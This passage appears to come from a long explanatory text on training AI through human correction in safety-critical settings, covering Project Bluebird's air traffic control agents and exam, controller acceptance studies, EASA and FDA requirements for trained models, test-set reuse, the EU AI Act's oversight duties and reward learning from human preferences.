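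The controller interacted with a display that calculated distances. He finished all his solutions before the agent began to learn, so he never corrected one of its suggestions. Despite the program's name, this was therefore not interactive machine learning in the sense of Crayons. Letting him correct the agent looks feasible, because 100 training episodes took about 45 seconds on an ordinary computer. The program could show him the agent's turning point for a new conflict, let him drag it to a better place, and retrain, but nobody knows whether that would produce a better agent.

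The experiment was simple in other ways too. All the aircraft flew at the same speed, only one could turn, and it could not climb or descend. Tran and colleagues also assumed that the controller solved similar conflicts the same way each time, and they recommended further research on whether controllers do so.

### When controllers reject their own advice

Other researchers had already tested how much it matters that a machine's advice resembles a controller's own solutions. They recorded how 16 controllers solved a set of conflicts, then later showed each one unrecognisable replays with her own solutions presented as the machine's advice. Controllers accepted this advice more often than solutions unlike their own, agreed with it more and responded faster. Westin, Borst and colleagues summarise these results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

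The controllers nevertheless rejected some of their own earlier solutions. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn used simulations with 14 controllers to examine three possible causes of these rejections. Controllers might not solve the same problem in the same way twice, they might distrust advice because they think it comes from a machine, or the display might present the solution in a way that puts them off.

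These explanations have different consequences for training. If a controller is inconsistent, more examples will show how much her choices vary but won't reveal a single preferred answer. If she distrusts machines, she would still reject some advice from a model that copied her perfectly. In either case, a rejection doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong thing, so software that treats every rejection as a correction will sometimes train the model away from what she would do herself.

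The larger study by Westin, Borst and colleagues found serious inconsistency in how individual controllers solved the same conflict. The researchers recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts, made up of six situations repeated six times and rotated to look new. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the pair.

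The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but there were too few examples for it to learn reliably. Suppose a controller turned the same aircraft in four of six repetitions. This suggests that she prefers to turn it about two-thirds of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal models by hand. They had enough data to train a network on the whole group's solutions. Its outputs were classes, such as turning aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees, so it could not average a left turn with a right one.

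Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers returned and received suggestions from three sources: their personal model, the group model, and an optimised model that did not use their preferences. The results varied by situation. In one Italian test, controllers agreed most with the optimised suggestions. In one of the two Swedish tests, they preferred both the personal and group suggestions to the optimised ones. In the other, they liked the group suggestions least.

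Part of the explanation may be each suggestion's target distance between the aircraft. The optimised model's target was 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. In the first situation, Italian controllers changed the optimised suggestion's distance by an average of 0.5 miles and their personal model's by 1.6. Swedish controllers changed the optimised distance by 2.0 miles and the personal one by 0.7. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised suggestion's also tended to respond to it more favourably.

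Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their evidence is mixed. The personal models did not always perform best and were not really trained models. The researchers' suggestion for future work is more convincing. A controller could set her preferred distance between aircraft, and an optimiser could find solutions that respect it. She would provide one number rather than hundreds of examples, and engineers could prevent her from setting it below the legal minimum.

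The study also tested explanations. Some suggestions came with a diagram of the safe headings, and some with a text that gave the intended distance as well. The explanations did not increase acceptance overall, and the trend was towards lower acceptance. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail made it easier for controllers to see when a suggestion differed from what they wanted. An explanation should also help people reject advice that doesn't suit them, so this result isn't necessarily a failure.

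None of these experiments shows whether the controllers' own solutions were good. A controller's acceptance of the advice shows that she is willing to use it. A model that copies her may also copy a habit of leaving too little margin, and she is unlikely to notice an error that matches her own practice.

### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

A controller can't let a half-trained agent direct real aircraft, so researchers need a simulator. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control in much of the UK. It has built a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real system that draws on the system's own data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for the London Area Control Centre.

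The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, together with controllers' instructions, flight plans and weather data. It divides the airspace into the same 32 sectors as the real centre. A researcher can hand one sector to an agent while the twin replays real traffic in the others. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, it stops following its historical path and responds to the agent's instructions.

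Real aircraft don't all respond the same way. A heavily loaded one climbs more slowly, and airlines have different descent procedures. Pepper and colleagues therefore added random variation, learned from past flights, to a standard model of aircraft performance. An agent trained on perfectly predictable aircraft could come to rely on exact timings that would never occur in practice.

Pepper and colleagues checked the model against a week of real traffic, using its single most likely prediction for each aircraft. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. The error in airspeed fell from 23 knots to 17. These are large improvements, but an error of 566 feet per minute can still add up to more than half the vertical separation limit in one minute of descent, and a safe agent has to leave room for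 that. The twin also doesn't yet cover all the rare events that matter, and they leave radio failures and intruding aircraft to future work.

A simulation of a single sector can run about 50 times faster than real time, and up to 200 times faster in the simplest cases. This suits reinforcement learning, which may need thousands of hours of practice. To assess an agent, controllers can watch it at normal speed on a display like their own, take over individual aircraft, replay a run and comment on it.

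### The agents and who teaches them

By January 2026, the project had developed five mature agents, which work in very different ways. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and discussing training exercises with instructors. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety requirements. Neither is a neural network that learns from examples.

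*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a third agent, Mallard, which also uses experts' rules but simulates each plan before acting on it. It checks whether the aircraft would stay apart if the wind changed, a pilot responded late, or all communication failed for 15 minutes. This resembles the look-ahead method of Xu and colleagues, except that engineers built Mallard's simulator, while Xu's agent learned its own. Mallard is for future airspace in which aircraft keep to fixed lanes. UK controllers have reviewed its behaviour in preliminary walkthroughs, and it has resolved conflicts in simplified simulations.

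The project has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards that researchers designed. In one experiment, an agent guided two aircraft at the same height and received a safety reward of

$$r_s = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right)e^{-(m/5)^2},$$

where $d$ is the current distance between the aircraft in nautical miles, up to 150, and $m$ is the predicted closest approach. For aircraft 50 miles apart, the reward is −0.67 if they are about to collide, −0.25 if they will pass 5 miles apart and −0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart. Tran's agent had no reason to aim for more than 5 miles unless the controller did. This one always gains something by leaving a wider margin.

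*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the agent. One could turn an aircraft only 10° at a time, and software combined repeated turns into a single instruction. The other could choose a turn of any multiple of 10° up to 90°. In 100 test runs each, the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other once with the first version and nine times with the second. The task involved only two aircraft, which did not climb or descend, and one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

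No person corrected this agent while it learned, and it drew on controllers' knowledge only through the researchers' reward formulas. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues plan to refine such rewards with expert feedback, which would bring the project closer to interactive machine learning, but they have mostly not done this yet.

### An exam for trainee controllers

The project's most original contribution is probably its test, which is based on the five-month course that new NATS trainees take. The course includes about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. Over a year, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues held workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt it for machines. Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

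An exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each one and grades the agent on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with written reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent passes only if the assessor finds every competency satisfactory.

The exam covers four of the course's six competencies. Safety includes keeping aircraft apart, and controlling means giving timely and effective instructions. Planning requires the agent to anticipate problems, and coordination involves handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height and place. The researchers left out radio communication, which the software handles, and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

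The grades mean little unless instructors agree with each other. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That is far better than chance, but different instructors could still grade the same run differently. They agreed about as much when grading agents as when grading trainees.

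The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessor's comments mention no case in which either let two aircraft come too close. NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation, meaning that aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. When one aircraft has to climb through the height of another, an agent might calculate that the first will be safely above the second before they meet. But they could meet at the same height if the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly. A controller who ensures separation stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft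 until they have passed.

The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the comments list six such failures and one unsafe instruction.

Counting near misses would not have revealed these faults. Three half-hour runs without a loss of separation provide only 90 minutes of evidence, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as two losses an hour. An instructor can learn more from the same runs because she judges whether each decision would have been safe under other conditions.

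Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade because it satisfied three of the four requirements. That seems generous, since safety is the most important requirement and Hawk failed it both times. Even a pass would be only a first step, because human trainees who finish the course go on to more advanced training before they handle real traffic. A trainee also has common sense that the exam doesn't need to test, so a machine with the same grades may fail in situations that no instructor thought to include.

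### Comments that correct and grades that test

Hawk improved because its developers read the comments and rewrote its rules; the exam itself does not change the agents. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft did not reach the height agreed with the next sector. The developers gave this goal more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed height. After the assessor criticised Hawk's short-term planning, the developers also made it identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance.

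This is human correction, but a round took seven months rather than seconds, and programmers decided how to implement each comment. The slow loop has advantages for a safety-critical system. The developers know which rules they changed and why, and Hawk stays the same until they change it again. They can also ask the instructor what she meant. If she could correct a neural network directly, it might learn something other than what she intended, and the developers would find that harder to detect.

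The comments may also have weakened the test, because Carvell, Thomas and colleagues seem to have used the same three exam exercises in both rounds. The agent did not practise on these exercises, but its developers had read detailed criticism of its performance on them. Some of the improvement could therefore be specific to those exercises. Testing the agent on new ones would settle the question, and the project plans to release an open sector with both hand-designed and automatically generated scenarios.

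### Power grids, railways and learning in both directions

Like air traffic controllers, operators of power grids and railways have to solve problems quickly in a network where one change affects many others. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi et al., 2025) describes how AI assistants might work with all three groups. The article comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project.

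In a power grid, the assistant would suggest how to reroute current that could overload a line. On a railway, it would help staff revise the timetable after a delay. In air traffic management, it would help them divide the airspace into sectors as traffic changes. The assistant is meant to learn from operators' feedback, while operators learn from its suggestions. This goes further than Bluebird's exam, in which the developers receive the feedback. But the article only sets out aims and requirements, and does not report a trial of operators teaching an assistant.

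The experiments with air traffic controllers suggest that operators' responses would be hard to interpret in such a trial. An operator who rejects a suggestion may have seen a danger in it, or may prefer another, equally safe solution. The software should prompt her for the reason, at least when she has time to answer, because only the first kind of rejection is evidence about safety. Acceptance is also ambiguous, since during a busy shift she may accept a mediocre suggestion that is good enough.

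The operator also never sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she rejects a plan to reroute current and the grid stays stable, she can't tell whether the plan would also have kept it stable or caused a blackout. A simulator could run the rejected plan overnight from the same starting point. The model would then learn from the predicted result as well as from her opinion, though the prediction would be only as reliable as the simulation of the grid.

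Progress is harder to measure when the operator and the assistant adapt to each other. Suppose an operator accepts 60% of the assistant's suggestions in January and 85% in June. The assistant may have learned her preferences, or she may have got used to its way of working, including its mistakes. To find out, the project could have her solve a set of simulated problems without the assistant in both months and compare her solutions with those of the January and June models. If the June model matches her January solutions better than the January model did, the assistant has adapted to her. If her solutions have moved closer to the January model's, she has adapted to the assistant, and someone should check whether her solutions are still safe.

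## What aviation and medical regulators require of a trained model

Software can retrain a model within seconds of a controller dragging a suggested turning point or a doctor redrawing the edge of a tumour. The maker would usually have to convince a regulator that the new version is safe before it could guide a real aircraft or help to plan a patient's treatment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both published their expectations. EASA wants a model to stay the same once it is in service. The FDA also reviews a model before it goes on sale, but it can approve some later changes in the same review.

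### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation engineers normally justify software by tracing each part of the code to a requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 therefore adds a process called learning assurance, which is meant to give enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained component meets its requirements, and that it will work on data not used in training.

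This definition concerns errors in the process, such as unrepresentative data. A Crayons user who paints over a mislabelled patch of skin corrects an error in the output, but this does not fill any gaps in her collection of photographs.

Engineers often draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version is a W, with one V for the data and the learning and another for building the trained model into real equipment. Suppose a company is developing a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, a task similar to one of EASA's own use cases. The steps would be roughly these:

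1. The engineers write the requirements. They state what the system has to do and under what conditions, such as daylight approaches in at least five kilometres' visibility. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain for the whole system, and the operational design domain for the component that contains the model.
2. They collect and label pictures, then check that the labels are correct and that the pictures cover all the stated conditions. They keep the training, validation and test pictures separate.
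3. They choose the learning algorithm, its settings and the measures of success, and train the model.
4. They run the trained model on the test pictures, and check that small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, don't change its answers much.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion can alter its answers, for instance by rounding its parameters, so they test the converted model as well.
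6. They connect it to the camera and the displays and check the result against the original requirements. An independent reviewer also goes over the earlier work on the data and the learning.

Interactive correction belongs between the second and fourth steps. Each correction is a new label, so strictly speaking the engineers must check their data again. They can do this quickly during development and save the full set of tests for the version they intend to release.

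The first step is harder to reconcile with interactive training. A Crayons designer can find out what she wants while she paints, but an aviation engineer who realises that the camera must also recognise runways under snow has to change the written requirements, because nobody can judge whether the pictures are representative without knowing what they should represent. Writing down the conditions is a substantial job. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) describes them for an airborne collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, in more detail than others had for the same task.

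### Levels of autonomy and limits on risk

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. The 2024 paper has three levels, and EASA (2026) includes a Level 0 in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Division of work | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information without direct contact with the user or a link to her decisions | Sorting radar records for later study |
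| 1A | It adds to what she perceives | Highlighting two aircraft that may conflict |
| 1B | It helps her choose, and she decides and acts | Suggesting a turning point |
| 2A | It can act towards her goal, and she can override it | Sending the routine instructions she has delegated |
| 2B | It works with her towards a shared goal, and she can override it | Planning a busy sector together with her |
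| 3A | It decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Running a quiet sector and alerting a remote controller |
| 3B | It decides and acts without supervision | Running the sector alone |

The levels describe how a system operates, not how people trained it. A Level 3B system could be trained on thousands of human corrections and then operate without human supervision.

Approval for the higher levels is probably many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to EASA's direction as well as its pace. It told Halldale that current technology is too immature for rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

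EASA also limits how much harm a model's failure may cause. Aircraft makers give each component a development assurance level: A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. In the 2024 paper, EASA plans at first to restrict models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data to level D. For now, EASA won't accept a learned component where the target is less than one failure in a billion hours, so nobody has to show that one meets it.

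Conventional practice sometimes allows lower assurance levels for components that back each other up. EASA rules this out within a learned component, so adding an independent monitor might make the aircraft safer without reducing the evidence the model needs. EASA may loosen this restriction. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest draft, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its required level lowered by one step, except for the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

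EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules do not permit a certified system to keep learning during operations. Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change, while monitoring the version in service for problems.

This doesn't restrict interactive training before release, and the company can collect pilots' complaints afterwards as material for the next version. But it delays fixes. If the runway camera mistakes the same wet taxiway for a runway every rainy morning, pilots will have to put up with it until the company has tested an update and taken it through the change process. The delay seems justified to avoid flying with an untested model.

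### Where the aviation rules stand in 2026

None of this is binding yet. EASA describes its 2024 paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, although it can apply the material to individual certification projects. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal of general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal is supposed to connect these to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA's list of recent work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, doesn't include it.

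The 2024 paper mainly covers learning from labelled examples, such as a person's corrections to a picture. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which includes most of the methods in which a person blocks an agent or takes over from a robot. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a technical standard. Aviation companies usually show that they meet a regulator's requirements by following a standard the industry has agreed on. For machine learning, this will be a single document, issued by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-324 and by SAE International in the United States as ARP6983. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Its slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give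 June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's (2026) annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, lists the standard as under development.

Reinforcement learning will take longer here too. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists a report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. A company that wanted to certify a controller trained through takeovers would have to negotiate much of the method directly with EASA.

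### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A company that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. For a model that could improve every few months, this would mean repeated applications. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) instead lets the company include a plan for future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

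A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the maker intends to make. The second explains how the maker will develop, validate and release them, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure the model's performance and deliver the update. The third assesses the effects of the changes, including the risks and how the maker will control them.

Suppose a company sells software that outlines lung tumours for radiotherapy, and wants to retrain it on outlines that doctors have corrected. Its plan might allow four updates a year, using CT scans from the types of scanner the software already supports. Before each update, specialists who had not seen the model's output would outline the tumours of 300 new patients. The company would release the update only if the new model's outlines matched the specialists' closely enough to reach a stated Dice score, and the model missed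 no more separate nodules than the current version.

| Change | Covered by this plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new corrections, and the model passes the tests | Yes, so the company can release it without a new application |
| Retraining on new corrections, and the model fails | No, so the company records the failure and keeps the old version |
| Lowering the pass mark after a failure | No, because this changes the method that the FDA reviewed |
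| Outlining tumours on MRI scans | No, because the plan mentions only CT |
| Recommending a radiation dose | No, because this is a new use for the device |

The last three would generally need the FDA's agreement first. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding, so a maker can propose another approach. But a maker with an authorised plan has to follow it to avoid a new application.

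A plan can specify who may correct the model, how the company will check the corrections, and which tests the corrected model must pass. It can't list the corrections themselves, because a doctor decides what to correct only when she sees the model's outline of a tumour. Such a plan can still suit interactive training, because the FDA doesn't need to know the corrections in advance as long as the tests would catch a model that had learned the wrong thing from them.

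The tests have to be good enough to catch problems the company hasn't yet seen when it writes them. If its plan had used only the Dice score, an update that missed small nodules could have passed and gone to every hospital without further review.

### Recording one round of correction

Suppose an engineer training the runway camera sees it mistake a wet taxiway for the runway. She redraws the boundary in 12 pictures, the model retrains in a few seconds, and the mistake disappears from all 12. In a design tool, she would carry on. The table applies the two regulators' general requirements to this round of training and to a similar one in which a doctor adds a missed nodule to the tumour software's outline.

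| Question | Runway camera, under EASA's approach | Tumour software, under an FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | The engineer, and her training for the task | The doctor, and evidence that she meets the qualifications in the plan |
| What changed? | The old and new boundaries, and the model versions before and after | The old and new outlines, and the model versions before and after |
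| Why? | Reflections on a wet surface, a condition that the requirements include | A missed nodule, a kind of error that the plan allows retraining to correct |
| On which data? | The 12 pictures, their origin, and proof that none is in the test set | The patient's scan, the scanner type, and proof that the patient is not in the test set |
| Who checked it? | A second person for the labels, and an independent reviewer for the frozen version | A second specialist for the outline, and the planned tests on new patients |

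Software can fill in most of this record automatically, but the engineer has to explain why she made the corrections. Crayons stored every stroke but had no place for an explanation. Without one, a reviewer who finds 12 redrawn boundaries a year later can't tell whether they concern wet surfaces or poor light. Writing an explanation for every picture would take longer than correcting it, and the engineer would probably start to make fewer corrections. One sentence for the group of 12 should be enough.

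The last row needs the most judgment. A full independent check of every version would make interactive training too slow to be useful, and most versions last only seconds. It makes more sense to log every version and check only those that might go into service. The log has to include abandoned versions because the number of attempts affects how far the final test result can be trusted.

Labelling software can also weaken the check on labels. Many tools draw a first boundary for the engineer to correct, so one model helps produce the training data for the next one. EASA suggests in its 2026 paper that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. An engineer who only reviews the tool's boundary probably doesn't meet that condition, because people tend to accept labels that a model has filled in.

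### Turning the records into an argument

Developers need to explain why their logs justify trust in the model. Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for turning such evidence into a written argument. At each of the method's six stages, the developers state a claim, give the evidence for it and explain why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers call the complete argument a safety case.

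For the runway camera, the main claim might be that the model is safe enough to highlight the runway for pilots in the stated conditions. The table divides this claim into the smaller claims that would be needed under AMLAS, and lists a question that interactive training raises about each.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company knows how the model could contribute to an accident | Analysis of what happens if the display highlights a taxiway | Did corrections reveal a danger that the analysis left out? |
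| Requirements | The model's targets would keep that risk acceptable | Limits on missed and false runways in each condition | Did anyone loosen a limit to suit the model? |
| Data | The pictures are suitable and cover the conditions | Data log and label checks | Do the corrections cover only the errors people noticed? |
| Learning | The training method was appropriate | Log of versions and the reasons for keeping them | How many versions did the team try? |
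| Verification | The model meets its targets on pictures the developers never used | Independent test results | Had earlier versions faced the same pictures? |
| Deployment | It still meets them on the aircraft | Flight tests and a log of errors in service | Is this the version that passed? |

The claims depend on each other. If nobody thought of wet taxiways, the requirements won't cover them, the data may not contain them, and the model can still pass every test. The engineer's 12 corrections are therefore valuable evidence about the first two stages, whatever their effect on the model. A good team would look for other omissions, perhaps roads or frozen canals, and add them to the requirements.

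AMLAS makes such gaps easier to find, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. The developers who write the argument also want it to succeed, so an outsider should look for reasons each claim might be false. For an interactively trained model, the verification claim probably deserves the closest attention.

### Why repeated tests on the same data mislead

Interactive training produces many versions, and a team naturally wants to know whether each one is better than the last. Suppose it has a held-out set of $n$ pictures drawn independently from the conditions in which the camera will work. If the team fixes $k$ models before it sees any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence:

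$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.0 points for 100 models. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of models, $k$, only through the logarithm of $k$.

But a team that trains interactively corrects its model after each test instead of fixing all its models in advance, so each new model depends on how earlier ones scored on the same pictures. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) examines this problem. In the worst case, the error in the scores grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ models tested on $n$ pictures. For 100 models and 10,000 pictures, this is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how the team uses the scores.

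An extreme example shows how scores alone can do this. Suppose a program decides by coin toss whether each picture contains a runway. It will be right about half the time, but by luck it might score 50.4% or 49.7% on the test set. If the score is below 50%, the team reverses all its answers, which puts it slightly above. The team does this with 100 such programs and combines them by majority vote. Each was slightly lucky on these 10,000 pictures, and the vote adds the luck together. The combined program will score about

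$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \approx 53.2\%.$$

With 1,000 programs it would reach about 60%, but it would still be right only half the time on new pictures. A single program of this kind, chosen before the test, would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring 53.2%.

No engineer would deliberately build a runway detector this way, but a team does something similar if it keeps corrections that raise the score and discards those that lower it. The damage in practice is usually much smaller than the worst case. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred machine learning competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from reused test data. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but small errors in these competitions did not endanger lives, and a safety assessor also needs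 to know how wrong a score could be.

The simplest remedy is for the team not to look at or use the test set until its model is final. The margin is then 1.4 points. If the model fails and the engineers study the pictures it got wrong, they need a new test set before they can test again. Labelling another 10,000 pictures at 30 seconds each would take one person about two working weeks, and collecting them could require many more flights.

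The team could instead divide the 10,000 pictures into 20 sets of 500 and use each set once. This allows 20 unbiased tests, but the margin for each is about 6.1 points, too wide to distinguish most successive versions.

A third option is for an independent assessor to hold the pictures and answer only "pass" or "fail", stopping at the first pass. The team must use other pictures to decide what to correct. Until a model passes, the team hears only "fail", so it would submit the same sequence of models whichever pictures the assessor held. The models are in effect fixed in advance, so the margin for up to 100 attempts is 2.0 points rather than about 10. The drawback is that, unlike Project Bluebird's instructors, the assessor can't tell the engineers what went wrong.

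The same reasoning applies to tests that a model must pass without error. If the team may try up to 15 models on the same sealed set, the upper bound on the error rate rises from the rule of three's $3/n$ to $\ln(15/0.05)/n$, or about $5.7/n$. To show an error rate below 1%, the assessor needs about 570 cases instead of 300.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reveal more than a pass or a fail. Their software compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which reveals nothing new about the held-out cases. Otherwise it reports the held-out score with random noise added. The team can ask many more questions before the answers become unreliable, but the held-out scores are noisy and the method needs a large test set. For most safety-critical projects, a working set for daily corrections and a sealed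 one for the final decision would be easier to explain to a regulator.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds duties that apply across industries. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

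This requirement concerns the released system, so corrections during training don't satisfy it. A stop button may not satisfy it either. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe had a brake pedal, but the system's alert came too late for anyone to brake in time. EASA similarly warns in its 2026 paper that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether that person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

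Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems that continue to learn after release, it requires makers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, the tumour software might miss a small nodule, and a busy doctor might accept its outline. If the company then trains the software on that outline as a correct answer, the next version becomes slightly more likely to miss such nodules, and doctors accept more outlines that omit them.

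Freezing the model between updates slows this loop but doesn't stop it, since the same outlines can reach the model through offline retraining. The company should therefore check for the loop even if Article 15's rule on continued learning doesn't cover its product. It could have specialists outline some scans from scratch and see whether successive versions of the model drift away from those outlines. Article 43 is the Act's counterpart to the FDA's plans. If a system keeps learning, changes that its maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment.

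These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

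Article 108 of the Act requires aviation rules to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The Act doesn't impose Articles 14 and 15 directly on certified aircraft equipment, so aircraft makers will have to wait for EASA's second proposal, and the law that follows from it, to learn exactly what they must do and by when.

### From human oversight to 165 requirements

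"Effective oversight" is too vague for an engineer to test. Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) breaks the human side of the work into 165 requirements, including ones on roles, communication, errors and training. EASA's 2024 paper covers similar topics more briefly, including what the system explains to its user, how the system and user communicate, and what happens when either makes a mistake.

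Both are about people who work with a finished system, but a training interface needs similar care. The engineer who corrects the runway camera should be able to see whether her correction took effect and which other answers it changed. She also needs training for the task, and somebody has to decide who is responsible if her corrections make the model worse. Most interactive tools leave all of this to the user.

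A company given a long list of requirements may check each item against the design without ever observing anyone use it. Even if the display is clear, the roles are well defined and the training is complete, the engineer might still overlook one wet taxiway in ten. The company would need to plant errors, as well as use the checklist, to discover this.

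## Language models trained on human judgements

An engineer who corrects a runway camera can draw the right boundary herself, but someone training a chatbot often can't write the best answer to a legal or programming question. She can usually say which of two answers she prefers, so developers of language models (programs that generate text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) train them partly on comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this on a large scale, using Atari games and simulated robots rather than text.

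### How comparisons become a reward

One robot learned to do backflips, which nobody could easily demonstrate or describe in a formula. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. She could also call them equal or impossible to compare. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict her choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot's policy, using the reward model to score every step, so she didn't have to watch. Meanwhile, the software showed her clips of the robot's latest attempts, and her answers improved the reward model.

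If $R(A)$ is the total reward that the model predicts for clip $A$, the predicted probability that she will prefer $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip $A$ a total reward of 2 and clip $B$ a total reward of 1. It predicts that the person comparing them will choose $A$ with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 for $A$ and 1.31 for $B$. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model more.

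Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. If the reward model's totals for two options differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, this assumption reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so one mistake doesn't distort the model too much.

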